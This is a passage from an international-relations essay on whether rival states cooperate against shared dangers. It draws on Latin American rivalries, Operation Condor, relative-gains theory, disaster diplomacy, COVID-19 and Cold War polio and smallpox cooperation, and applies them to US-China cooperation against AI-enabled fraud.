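Fear of unrest probably affected how Western leaders pursued détente, but it is hard to show that this fear started it. Détente survived a serious crisis in October 1973, when the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during a war in the Middle East, but collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. By then, cooperation had spread to trade, a joint space flight and the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which covered borders and human rights. Mastny argued that the accords strengthened opposition movements in the communist states, so if the Soviet leaders signed them to make their rule safer, they miscalculated.

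### Latin American rivals with a common enemy

Christopher Darnton's *Rivalry and Alliance Politics in Cold War Latin America* (2014) comes closest to a direct test of whether a shared domestic threat reconciles rivals. The states he studied had all joined the 1947 Rio Treaty, an anticommunist alliance, and many feared communist insurgents at home. They also shared a protector, the United States, whose protection critics of functionalism regard as the real reason for western Europe's success. Yet several pairs remained rivals for decades.

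Darnton's explanation centres on institutions within each government. *Rivalry and Alliance Politics in Cold War Latin America* (Walcher, Field and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews with a reply from Darnton, calls it parochial-interest theory. An army can demand tanks because it has a dangerous neighbour, and a foreign ministry has influence over policy because it has a long dispute to manage. Both lose if the president makes peace, so they obstruct peace efforts.

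Darnton thinks an army will give up a rivalry only if it has a new enemy to fight, such as insurgents who threaten both countries, and too little money to fight both that enemy and the old rival. He thinks both conditions must hold in both countries. If money is plentiful, the army takes on the insurgents as a second task and keeps the rivalry. If money is short but there is no new enemy, the army stresses the old rival even more, because its budget depends on that rivalry. When both conditions hold, the army has a new mission that justifies its existence and can't fund the old one as well.

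His cases include many failures, which makes them more useful than a collection of famous reconciliations. Williams (2017) goes through the pairs in *Revisiting the Cold War in Latin America*, and their outcomes fit the theory closely.

| Rivals and period | Common internal threat | Tight resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1961 | Not yet a priority for either army | No | Stayed rivals |
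| Argentina and Brazil, 1979–80 | Yes | Yes | Reconciled |
| Honduras and Nicaragua, 1959–61 | Yes | Yes | Reconciled |
| El Salvador and Honduras, 1959–61 | Yes | Only in Honduras | Stayed rivals |
| Costa Rica and Nicaragua, 1959–61 | Yes | Only in Nicaragua | Stayed rivals |
| Argentina and Chile, 1980s | Yes | Yes | Reconciled |
| Ecuador and Peru, 1980s | Only in Peru | Yes | Stayed rivals |
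| Colombia and Venezuela, 1980s | Only in Colombia | Yes | Stayed rivals |
| Bolivia and Chile, 1980s | Only in Chile | Yes | Stayed rivals |

The Central American comparison is the most useful because the Cuban revolution of 1959 alarmed the governments of Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador at once. Honduras and Nicaragua signed an accord to stop insurgents from using a disputed border region as a base, then accepted a ruling by the International Court of Justice on who owned it. El Salvador and Honduras faced the same danger but did not settle their differences, and in 1969 they fought a short war.

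Darnton spent the most time on Argentina and Brazil, where he could read the foreign ministries' archives. Presidents of the two countries met in 1947, 1961 and 1972 to improve relations and failed each time. In 1961 Arturo Frondizi of Argentina and Jânio Quadros of Brazil tried to go around their own officials by dealing directly with each other and appealing to the public, but the armed forces blocked them. Darnton's article *A False Start on the Road to Mercosur* argues that the 1972 meeting failed because the armed forces and foreign ministries of both countries depended on the rivalry. Many people blamed tactless remarks by the Argentine president, Alejandro Lanusse.

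The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 then strained the budgets of Argentina and Brazil. In 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams, and the next year the Argentine and Brazilian presidents signed agreements on trade and nuclear cooperation. The improvement in relations lasted through the debt crisis and the return of civilian government in both countries, and led to the trade bloc Mercosur in 1991.

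Michael Neagle, one of the reviewers in Walcher and colleagues, points out that guerrilla movements in both countries were in decline by 1979. If the shared danger caused the reconciliation, it should have done so earlier, when the danger was greater. Darnton can answer that the cause was the armies' new role in internal security, which outlasted the guerrillas, but this makes the danger itself less important. Neagle also wonders whether Darnton chose the reconciliations that best fitted his theory.

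The historian Thomas Field doubts that "petty bureaucratic greed" kept old quarrels alive, since the states also had real grievances. Darnton answers that grievances, like national culture, change slowly and so cannot easily explain why a rivalry ended when it did. Scarcity varies more and fits the dates better, although eight pairs of states is a small sample for a general rule.

Rivals that reconcile to protect their regimes may stay reconciled only as long as those regimes last. Honduras and Nicaragua were on good terms while both had anticommunist governments. In 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing rebel group, overthrew Nicaragua's dictator, and within a few years Honduras was sheltering an American-backed army that was trying to overthrow the Sandinistas. The old border settlement survived even though the two governments were no longer friendly.

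Darnton concluded that outsiders who want to reconcile rivals can prolong the rivalry by giving aid, because aid lets an army fight insurgents and prepare for war with its neighbour at the same time. He found the same pattern between Algeria and Morocco, which both faced Islamist insurgencies but could afford to double their military establishments. Field objected that a government short of aid might fall to the insurgents or find another patron, and Darnton agreed that economic pressure can also lead to aggression or repression. He still saw "a yawning gap between identifying a common enemy and achieving lasting cooperation".

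That gap is likely to be wide for the United States and China. Both can afford to pursue AI-enabled criminals while preparing against each other, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies use the rivalry to justify large budgets. By Darnton's reasoning, a new danger from AI would add to the work of these organizations without taking any of it away.

### Operation Condor

Police forces can cooperate closely while their governments remain enemies. In November 1975 Manuel Contreras, the head of Chile's secret police, brought together his counterparts from Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay to found Operation Condor. Four of the five countries were dictatorships, and the armed forces overthrew Argentina's elected government the following March. All five governments feared left-wing opponents, thousands of whom had fled to neighbouring countries. The members pooled their files, set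 up a secure telex network and hunted exiles together. Foreign agents worked with Argentine police in Buenos Aires to kidnap refugees, many of whom never reappeared. Condor's joint operations went well beyond the exchange of information in most proposals for AI.

Argentina and Chile also disputed three small islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. A court of arbitration gave the islands to Chile in 1977, but Argentina rejected the decision. In December 1978 Argentina's military rulers ordered an invasion, then called it off at the last moment and accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II. The two countries' secret police had worked together for three years, but that had not helped settle the dispute.

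The rulers started cooperating because they saw a shared danger, but their cooperation did not spread to other issues. The secret police needed each other's help because exiles crossed borders, and they could exchange prisoners without trusting each other's admirals. Condor was secret, so it created none of the public support that Mitrany and Ernst Haas relied on in their theories. Brazil also joined Condor, but its rivalry with Argentina likewise continued until the hydroelectric agreement.

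Argentina and Chile signed a peace treaty in November 1984. Darnton attributes it to the debt crisis and to armies that had turned toward internal security. But Argentina had also lost the Falklands war in 1982 and returned to civilian rule in 1983, which left its generals too weak to resist. The case fits Darnton's theory but doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

### Who decides what counts as a threat

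Regime-security scholars would expect rulers to care most about AI dangers that could turn crowds or soldiers against them. Fraud ruins many households but seldom brings down a government, unless the losses are large enough to cause protests or a bank run. A convincing fake video during a political crisis could bring one down quickly. But rulers have more reason to suspect a rival of making such a video than of committing fraud, so the danger they fear most may also be the hardest to treat as shared.

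Rulers also decide who counts as dangerous. Condor's targets included trade unionists and politicians as well as armed guerrillas. One was Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister whom Chilean agents killed with a car bomb in Washington in 1976. The police union of German states between 1851 and 1866 also pursued political opponents across borders. Nepal's agreement with China helped Chinese troops put down the Tibetan revolt. Fravel warns that the source of such peace is "not necessarily benign", and Field questions whether presidents deserve praise for secret deals that served alliances against insurgents.

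More cooperation between rival governments is not always better for people in the two countries. A shared list of accounts that receive stolen money would protect them, but a shared list of people who spread "harmful information" could expose dissidents to both governments, especially since the two disagree about what is harmful.

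## The sceptical view: rivalry outweighs a shared danger

A government may want a rival's help against a danger at home and still refuse it, because the rival would benefit too. Realists expect such refusals to be common, while functionalists expect them to become rarer as people learn the benefits of working together. Ernst Haas wrote of western Europe in the 1960s that "the argument is no longer over the slice of the pie" but over how to make the pie bigger. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, quoted this remark in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) and disagreed, arguing that governments never stop comparing their gains with those of others.

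### Grieco's argument

No world government exists to protect states from attack or make them keep their promises. Grieco concluded that each state must watch its strength relative to its partners', since a partner may one day turn its gains into weapons. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) cites Grieco's prediction that a state will stay out of a joint arrangement, quit it or do as little as possible under it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when it gains a great deal itself. American export controls on advanced chips follow this reasoning, since the United States accepts lost sales for its own firms in order to hold China back.

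A simplified formula shows how this worry can defeat a deal that would help both sides:

value to A = A's gain − k × B's gain

The number k measures how much A fears B. If k is zero, A ignores B's gains. If k is one, A minds B gaining a dollar as much as losing a dollar of its own.

Suppose tracing stolen money together would save one rival 10 billion dollars and the other 6 billion. If k, the weight each state puts on the other's gain, is 0.5 for both, the deal is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 to the first state and 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 to the second, so both accept. If k is 0.7, the deal is still worth 5.8 to the first state, but it is worth 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 to the second, which gives up 6 billion dollars to deny its rival 10 billion. The second state refuses whenever k is above 0.6, its own gain divided by its rival's.

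Grieco's own formula subtracts k times the gap between the two states' gains, rather than k times the rival's whole gain. It leads to the same choices with k on a different scale, so the second state refuses once k passes 1.5 instead of 0.6. Lieshout noticed that this formula is milder than Grieco's wording. If a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60, Grieco's wording implies that the state will refuse. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts.

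Grieco thought k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher toward an old adversary, in matters of security, for a state whose power was declining, and where gains could easily be turned into power in other fields. By these standards, fraud should be one of the easier subjects for the United States and China to cooperate on, since money returned to pensioners adds little to military power.

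### When relative gains matter

Under this formula, a worse shared danger can make a state less willing to cooperate. If fraud doubles, joint work saves twice as much, and the gains become 20 and 12. With k at 0.7, the second state now values the deal at 12 − 0.7 × 20 = −2, so it has even more reason to refuse. A worse danger promotes cooperation only if it also makes the gains more equal or the rivals less afraid of each other.

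Lieshout objected that Grieco had ignored what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A state may hate that its ally will gain more from an alliance against a common enemy, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction. The objection is a good one for extreme dangers, and it helps explain the Soviet-American alliance against Germany. Fraud does not threaten either the United States or China with destruction, so either could refuse to cooperate against it and survive.

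Robert Powell asked in 1991 why states would care about relative gains at all. In his model, states care only about their own welfare. Two states first trade and may then fight, and the one that gained more from trade is more likely to win. If war would bring only small losses, a state that falls behind has to fear an attack, so it refuses unequal deals. It accepts them if the losses would exceed what the winner could gain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains that Powell thought both sides of the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. A dangerous environment makes states worry about relative gains, so that worry needs explaining. Likewise, a researcher who infers a high k from a state's refusal can't then use k to explain the refusal.

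War between the United States and China would be ruinous for both, so Powell's model leaves room for agreements on crime. It leaves less room for agreements that involve advanced AI. If leaders believe that AI could let one side disable the other's weapons, war may look less ruinous to whichever side is ahead, and its rival will fear even a small lead.

Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, showed that the number of states matters. If A refuses a deal with B, B can make one with C instead, and A falls behind them both. Suppose a state fears five others equally and subtracts k times their average gain. If only B gains, its gain of 10 averages to 2 across the five, and the second state in the example values the deal at 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.6. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, concluded from Snidal's work that relative gains rarely prevent cooperation among more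 than two states, or where the possible absolute gains are large. Snidal's result is less reassuring for AI because Washington fears Beijing far more than it fears Tokyo or Brussels, so an average across all of them understates the problem.

### Keohane's case for institutions

Robert Keohane accepted that states are selfish and that nobody can enforce their promises, but still expected them to cooperate. His argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments each promise to arrest gangs in their own country that rob the other's citizens. If both keep the promise, each loses 1, the cost of the police work. If both cheat, each loses 5 to the gangs. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each government is better off cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and lose 5, although they would have lost only 1 if both had kept the promise.

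If the game is repeated over three rounds, each government loses 15 if both cheat but only 3 if both are honest. A government can then have a reason to keep its promise now so that the other will help later. This works only if each can see what the other has done and neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would have a reason to cheat in that round, and therefore in the rounds before it.

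International institutions can make states' conduct easier to see and give officials a regular place to bargain. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) compared regimes, his term for sets of shared rules and procedures, to contracts rather than governments. States regularly bend or break the rules when it suits them. Keohane thought regimes are useful mainly because each state learns what to expect from the others and has a working relationship it can adapt to new problems. Unlike Ernst Haas's theory, his doesn't depend on anyone transferring their loyalty to the institution.

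Keohane and Martin applied the same reasoning to relative gains. An institution can show who is gaining what and help its members divide the gains more evenly over time. In the example with gains of 10 and 6, suppose the first state pays 1 to the second, perhaps by funding its investigators. The gains are now 9 and 7. If k is still 0.7, the deal is worth 4.1 to the first state and 0.7 to the second, so both accept. But each government has to believe the figures, and few would willingly show a rival which of their banks lose the most money.

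*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes two further objections. If one player can eliminate the other, there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. And when states divide something they both want, a better share for one always means a worse share for the other. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border, which left India with less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. Stopping a fraud gang is different because one government's gain need not be the other's loss, though they can still quarrel over who pays and whose police take charge.

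Keohane and Martin concede that institutions cannot help two states whose interests conflict completely. They point to the money and effort that governments put into NATO, the European Union and world trade rules as evidence that institutions matter. Most of those governments were already friendly, so this is weaker evidence that institutions matter between rivals.

### Disaster diplomacy

Natural disasters are a useful test of the sceptical view because they create a need for help that neither government planned. Ilan Kelman and other researchers have studied cases ranging from drought in southern Africa to hurricanes that threaten both Cuba and the United States. E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* gives the overall conclusion that work on disasters can speed up diplomacy that already has other causes but does not create new diplomacy.

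The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 was followed by peace in one civil war and renewed fighting in another. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, where efforts to restart talks had begun before the tsunami, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in August 2005. In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers agreed to manage foreign aid jointly, but opponents feared that this would strengthen the Tigers, and the supreme court suspended key parts of the agreement. Full-scale war resumed in 2006. The Sri Lankan dispute over aid closely resembles Grieco's problem, although the two sides were not rival states.

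The Greek-Turkish thaw of 1999 also had causes that predated that year's earthquakes. Yildiz traces some of them to Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish insurgents fighting Turkey. Greek officials had helped him travel after Syria expelled him, and Turkey captured him in February 1999 after he left the Greek embassy in Nairobi. The Greek foreign minister lost his job over the scandal, and his successor, George Papandreou, began the talks with Turkey. Turkey also wanted to join the European Union, where Greece had a veto, and Greece wanted Turkish help in calming the Balkans.

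Even during the thaw, joint work on disasters faltered when it raised territorial issues. *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction* describes a European Union programme for the border region that had collapsed by 2006, after Turkey objected to terms such as "cross-border". Each country offered to run a tsunami warning centre for the eastern Mediterranean, but neither centre shared live readings from its tide gauges. The joint rescue unit that the foreign ministers announced in 1999 held its first live exercise in December 2010, with 25 rescuers.

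Local officials sometimes cooperated more closely. In November 2007, when a flood threatened the Greek village of Nea Vissa, the heads of the Greek and Turkish border provinces met every day, and their teams reinforced the river banks together. Functionalists can fairly cite this as practical cooperation between rivals. But it did not lead to a lasting agreement, because the Turkish government treated the border river as a matter of defence.

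Kelman's conclusion is hard to refute because hostile governments have nearly always had some contact before a disaster, and a researcher can call that contact the true start of any improvement in relations. Earthquake emergencies also pass quickly, unlike crime, and a danger that lasted for years might put more pressure on rivals to cooperate.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 lasted for years and killed more than a million people in the United States and probably more than a million in China, most of the latter after the government lifted its strict controls in December 2022. Both countries needed vaccines and early warning of new variants, and both suffered when outbreaks abroad closed factories and ports.

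Before COVID-19, China and the United States had worked together on SARS, a related disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The Davis Institute, an Israeli research centre, cites SARS as a precedent for cooperation between the two countries on health. It killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and nobody in the United States, but the two countries' health agencies expanded their joint work afterwards. By the time COVID-19 appeared, the governments were in a trade war, and the United States had cut the staff of its disease-control agency in China from about 47 to about 14. The two countries cooperated less on the deadlier disease, which fits Kelman's view that earlier relations matter more than the disaster.

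There was some cooperation at first. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and American companies began designing vaccines within days. In February the United States helped deliver donated medical supplies to China. But China put off American offers to send disease specialists, and by March the two governments were blaming each other. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Donald Trump called it the "Chinese virus". *U.S.-China Relations in the Age of COVID-19* (2020), from ICAS, a Washington think tank with Chinese backing, describes a "war of words" that affected the global response.

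Fear of public anger made this worse. Both governments had made mistakes that cost lives, and each could deflect criticism by accusing the other. A frightened ruler who needs someone to blame may therefore accuse a rival rather than seek its help, contrary to the assumption behind the regime-security argument.

The quarrel also hindered work with other countries. In March 2020 the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on the words "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council did not call for a global ceasefire until July, because Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization. Trump accused that organisation of serving China, and the United States announced that it would leave. The next president, Joe Biden, cancelled the withdrawal.

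The United States and China also had an opportunity to cooperate on vaccines. Brookings' *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox* urged them to distribute vaccines together, but foresaw two obstacles: Washington's hardening policy and Western fears that China or Russia would obtain valuable intellectual property. The fear about intellectual property is a worry about relative gains, since a country that learns to make a new kind of vaccine keeps that knowledge after the epidemic. Each country distributed its own vaccines. A new president in Washington was not enough to restore cooperation. When infections surged in China in the winter of 2022–23, Beijing declined an American offer of vaccines, although the American ones generally gave better protection than its own.

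China also tried to benefit from the pandemic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, it used exports of masks and vaccines to gain influence while the United States struggled with its own outbreak. The Belfer Center's *Can Vaccine Diplomacy Shape New World Order* cites a figure of more than 1.4 billion dollars for Chinese exports of pandemic supplies between 1 March and 4 April 2020. The attempt may have failed, since the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, judged that China's pandemic diplomacy lowered its prestige on balance. But governments decide whether to cooperate before they know whether such efforts will work, so expecting an advantage can be enough to stop them from cooperating.

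COVID-19 is strong evidence that a large common danger is not enough to bring rivals together. American and Chinese scientists continued to publish research on the virus together, as functionalists would expect, but they could not make their governments cooperate. The pandemic is weaker evidence about fraud, because many Americans partly blamed the Chinese government for it. The outbreak began in China, and local officials there suppressed early warnings. Gangs that rob people in both countries from a third country give the two governments less reason to blame each other.

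### Where the three views disagree

The functionalist, regime-security and sceptical views give different answers to four questions about rivals that face a common danger.

| Question | Functionalist | Regime-security | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger enough to start cooperation? | Yes, if the task is specific and technical | Only if it frightens the rulers and the rival can help | Rarely, unless relations are already improving |
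| Does cooperation survive a crisis? | Yes, once enough people depend on it | Yes, while the rulers still need it | Rarely, because a crisis makes each side fear the other's gains more |
| What if one rival profits from the danger? | Joint work can continue if both still benefit | It depends on whether the profit makes its rulers safer | The rival that profits has little reason to help, and the other stops trusting it |
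| Does cooperation spread? | Yes, slowly, to neighbouring tasks | Only to other deals that protect the rulers | No, because each new field reopens the question of who gains more |

Like the sceptics, Keohane assumes that governments act out of self-interest, but he is more hopeful about cooperation in a crisis. He would expect it to survive if each side can check the other's conduct and expects to need the other's help again.

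The question about profit is hard to answer because the profit may go to only part of a state. The armies in Darnton's Latin American cases profited from rivalries that their countries could hardly afford. Similarly, a province may earn money from fraud gangs that the national government wants to close down.

All three views allow for some cooperation in calm years, so a crisis is a better test. If police forces keep exchanging fraud cases while their governments expel each other's diplomats, that supports the functionalist view. If they drop the fraud cases but keep hunting each other's dissidents, the regime-security view explains it best. The sceptics' case is strongest when all cooperation stops even though both countries were still benefiting from it.

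## Polio and smallpox: cooperation against disease in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against two diseases while preparing for war with each other. Polio, which can paralyse its victims, was the more clearly shared danger. It struck between 28,500 and 57,200 Americans a year from 1950 to 1955. Soviet cases then rose sharply, to between 17,000 and 22,000 a year from 1955 to 1958, according to Smirnova's *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (2023), which draws on Soviet health ministry files and the American virologist Albert Sabin's papers. Smallpox no longer circulated in either country by then, although travellers could still bring it in.

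### Sabin's vaccine and the Soviet trials

The first successful polio vaccine, developed by the American Jonas Salk, contained killed virus. It greatly reduced paralysis, but its protection weakened over time and it was expensive, partly because manufacturers grew the virus in monkey kidney tissue. Sabin's vaccine used live strains that he had bred to be too weak to cause the disease. People could swallow it, and it cost much less. Vaccinated children also passed the weakened virus on in their stools, which could immunise people around them. The main worry was that a weakened strain might regain the ability to cause disease.

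Sabin could not run a large trial in the United States. Millions of American children had already received Salk's vaccine, so a low rate of polio among them would have proved little about Sabin's. Americans were also wary of polio vaccines after a faulty batch of Salk's gave almost 200 people paralytic polio in 1955. *Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018) describes how Sabin and two competitors looked for trial sites abroad instead. The Soviet Union had millions of unvaccinated children and a health service that could reach them quickly, but it lacked a cheap vaccine that gave lasting protection.

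Their contact began during the thaw after Stalin's death. Early in 1956 three Soviet virologists, Mikhail Chumakov, Marina Voroshilova and Anatoly Smorodintsev, came to the United States to study the production of Salk's vaccine, and met Sabin. Sabin spent a month in the Soviet Union that summer. The FBI and the State Department approved of the exchange, although the Defense Department warned that the materials could help make biological weapons. Smirnova found that Sabin wrote detailed reports on his Soviet colleagues for the American army and needed Defense Department permission to send them his strains.

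Smorodintsev obtained permission for trials in April 1957 and vaccinated 67 children, then 150, then 2,010, and in 1958 about 20,000. Chumakov, who directed a polio institute in Moscow, asked Sabin for "the greatest possible amount" of vaccine and received enough for 300,000 children. By the end of 1959, more than 15 million people in 14 Soviet republics had taken it. That December, the health minister ordered the vaccination of all 77 million people between two months and twenty years old by the following July.

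Polio became rare in the Soviet Union within a few years. In East Germany it almost disappeared within a year of the 1960 campaign (Wanke and Bruns, 2022, *Die Impfaktion gegen Poliomyelitis in der DDR im Jahr 1960*). Hungary began national vaccination with Sabin's vaccine in December 1959. The United States was still relying on Salk's vaccine then and adopted Sabin's nationally four years later. The Soviet organisers took risks to move so fast. Smorodintsev's early subjects included about 1,200 children in Leningrad orphanages. When one child became paralysed, he privately blamed an earlier infection and told health officials that the vaccine was safe. Scientists later accepted that the live vaccine paralyses a few people for every million doses.

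Western experts distrusted the Soviet results, and the United States accepted them only after the World Health Organization (WHO) sent a specialist to inspect the trials. The two countries also competed for credit. Soviet officials and newspapers sometimes called Chumakov and Smorodintsev the vaccine's inventors. In 1961 an American health official, Alexander Langmuir, assured Congress that all the questions "were started and worked on in this country".

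Polio helped start this cooperation, but the thaw was also necessary. The Soviet Union had polio outbreaks in the 1940s, when Stalin's government allowed little contact with American scientists. Once contact was possible, the rise in cases gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to work with them. The exchange survived the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956, a few months after Sabin's visit, and Khrushchev's Berlin ultimatum in November 1958, shortly before Chumakov's largest trials.

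But Cold War rivals did not always share the vaccine so easily. In 1961, when more than 4,000 West Germans caught polio, East Germany publicly offered its neighbour three million doses of Sabin's vaccine. West Germany refused the offer, which it regarded as propaganda. The disease and the vaccine were the same as in the Soviet trials, but accepting would have given a rival government a public victory.

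### Zhdanov's proposal and the American delay

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its most common form killed about a third of those who caught it. By the 1950s vaccination had stopped it from circulating in Europe and North America, but it remained common in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, that member countries eradicate smallpox everywhere.

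*Re-assessing the Foundations* traces the WHO's concern with smallpox to its first assembly in 1948, and the WHO's first director-general had already proposed eradication in 1953. Zhdanov added a superpower's support and a promise of 25 million doses a year. The Soviet vaccine was freeze-dried, so it could survive in hot countries with few refrigerators.

His case was that one worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating country by country indefinitely. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Air travel exposed more distant countries too, so they all had to keep vaccinating their people.

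The United States showed little interest. It was already paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviet Union had no role, Erez Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010). Soviet officials suspected that the malaria campaign was meant to spread American influence, and American officials saw the smallpox proposal as a Soviet attempt to take the lead. The World Health Assembly endorsed smallpox eradication in 1959 but set aside no special funds. For several years the programme had a budget of 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field.

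The Americans held back for seven years even though the disease, the vaccine and a detailed proposal were all there. This delay is important evidence about how cooperation starts, though it is easy to pass over in histories of smallpox eradication.

American officials changed their minds about smallpox eradication for two reasons. First, the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. American specialists began to recommend smallpox as a better target, since it had no animal hosts and the people who spread it had visible symptoms. Second, the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted an inexpensive and uncontroversial way to show that the United States believed in international cooperation. In May 1965 Johnson announced that the United States was ready to help end smallpox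 by 1975.

Peter Haas's account of expert networks fits part of this story, because specialists agreed on the target before politicians did. But they made little progress until the White House needed a gesture. Cold War rivalry had delayed American support, but it also helped to bring it about, because officials justified health programmes to Americans as a way of fighting communism, which they thought would spread among the sick and poor.

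### How the campaign worked

The WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, feared that failing to eradicate smallpox, after failing with malaria, would ruin the organisation's reputation. His senior officials insisted that an American run the programme, so that the United States would have to lead the effort it had called for. In 1966 the assembly approved 2.4 million dollars for the programme's first full year, by the narrowest margin of any budget vote in the WHO's history.

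The new head was Donald A. Henderson, an epidemiologist from the CDC, the American disease-control agency. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian, since the proposal had been theirs. Henderson was therefore nervous when he asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to continue the vaccine donations. Venediktov told him that the Soviet side had "checked you out", considered him an honest scientist and would support him. Venediktov could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but he added that a planned economy usually met its production quotas once they were set.

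When the intensified programme began in 1967, smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The original plan was to vaccinate whole populations. According to *Smallpox*, a history of the strategy, this had failed in West and Central Africa and in India because much of the vaccine was of poor quality. Outbreaks continued there even after health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people in the census.

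The programme turned to surveillance and containment, often called ring vaccination. Searchers looked for people with the rash, isolated each patient they found, vaccinated everyone nearby and watched for new cases. If another person fell ill, they repeated these steps around that person. Smallpox suited this method because it usually spread through close contact, its rash was easy to spot, and vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the illness. A small team could therefore stop an outbreak without vaccinating the whole country.

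More than 150,000 health workers took part, most of them from the affected countries. They kept working through the Nigerian civil war and the war over Bangladesh, and often had to negotiate access with the parties to a conflict. Some used force, and Manela recounts how one team in India broke into a tribal leader's home at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

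The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine, 1.4 billion of them directly to affected countries. The United States gave about 190 million doses and $25 million in direct payments, and was also the largest contributor to the WHO's general budget. The Center for Global Development estimates that international donors spent $98 million and the affected countries $200 million, for a combined average of about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. It calculates that every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

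Henderson took care to protect Soviet pride. He gave the Soviet Union credit for proposing the programme, and when some of its vaccine fell short of the standard, he dealt with it privately. Before each annual assembly he briefed both superpowers' delegations, whose support helped him press governments that were making slow progress. He recalled only one failure in their cooperation. The Soviet co-author of the final report insisted on leaving out a phrase about the "final inch" of a task, which staff had adopted from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn.

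Manela thinks Henderson made the partnership sound smoother than it was. He argues that it survived partly because neither government's leaders paid much attention after approving the programme, which left officials like Henderson and Venediktov room to act. The WHO also gave them a neutral place to work and could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Reinhardt, in *The End of a Global Pox*, treats the campaign as an exercise of American power. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can seek influence through a programme that also helps its rival.

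### Why eradication suits rivals

The economist Scott Barrett has explained why eradication creates unusual incentives. With most shared problems, a country can benefit from others' work without helping. If its neighbours cut their pollution, it breathes cleaner air even if its own factories change nothing. But eradication has to succeed everywhere at the same time. *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* (Barrett, 2004) says the outcome depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. A single country that keeps the disease, however small, can undo everyone else's success.

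This gives rich countries a selfish reason to help poor ones. Suppose two rivals each spend 10 million dollars a year on vaccination, and the last country with the disease needs 30 million to eliminate it. If the rivals pay half each, both can stop vaccinating. Each pays 15 million and saves 100 million over ten years, a net gain of 85 million.

The deal is also worthwhile for rivals who worry a lot about relative gains. If each side subtracts 0.7 times the other's gain, as in the earlier fraud example, the deal is worth 85 − 0.7 × 85 = 25.5 to each. When gains are equal, the deal remains worthwhile as long as each rival cares less about the other's gain than about its own. But if one rival pays the whole 30 million, it gains 70 while the other gains 100. The deal is then worth 70 − 0.7 × 100 = 0 to the rival that pays, so it has no reason to go ahead. In the smallpox campaign, the Soviet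 Union contributed mostly vaccine and the United States mostly money, so both could say they were doing a substantial share.

After eradication, a country that broke the agreement by letting smallpox return would endanger its own people, whereas a country that cheats on an arms treaty may gain an advantage over its rival.

However, the money for smallpox eradication was hard to raise and success was never inevitable, even though Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the cost. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes part of the difficulty to free-riding, since a rich country could hope that another would pay to help the poorer ones. Barrett concluded in an earlier paper that eradication generally requires strong international institutions. Keohane would agree, although the WHO of 1967 was reluctant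 and acted mainly because its members pushed it.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

Barrett's reasoning leaves out the possibility that a state could keep the smallpox virus and use it as a weapon. The end of vaccination would make that weapon more powerful, because each new generation would grow up without immunity.

The Soviet Union secretly worked on a smallpox weapon while it was supplying most of the vaccine for the eradication campaign. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and described the work in his book *Biohazard*. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and killed three. The authorities contained the outbreak but did not report it to the WHO. A former Soviet general later attributed it to a weapons test on a nearby island, although some researchers dispute this. The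 Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons after it signed the 1972 treaty banning them.

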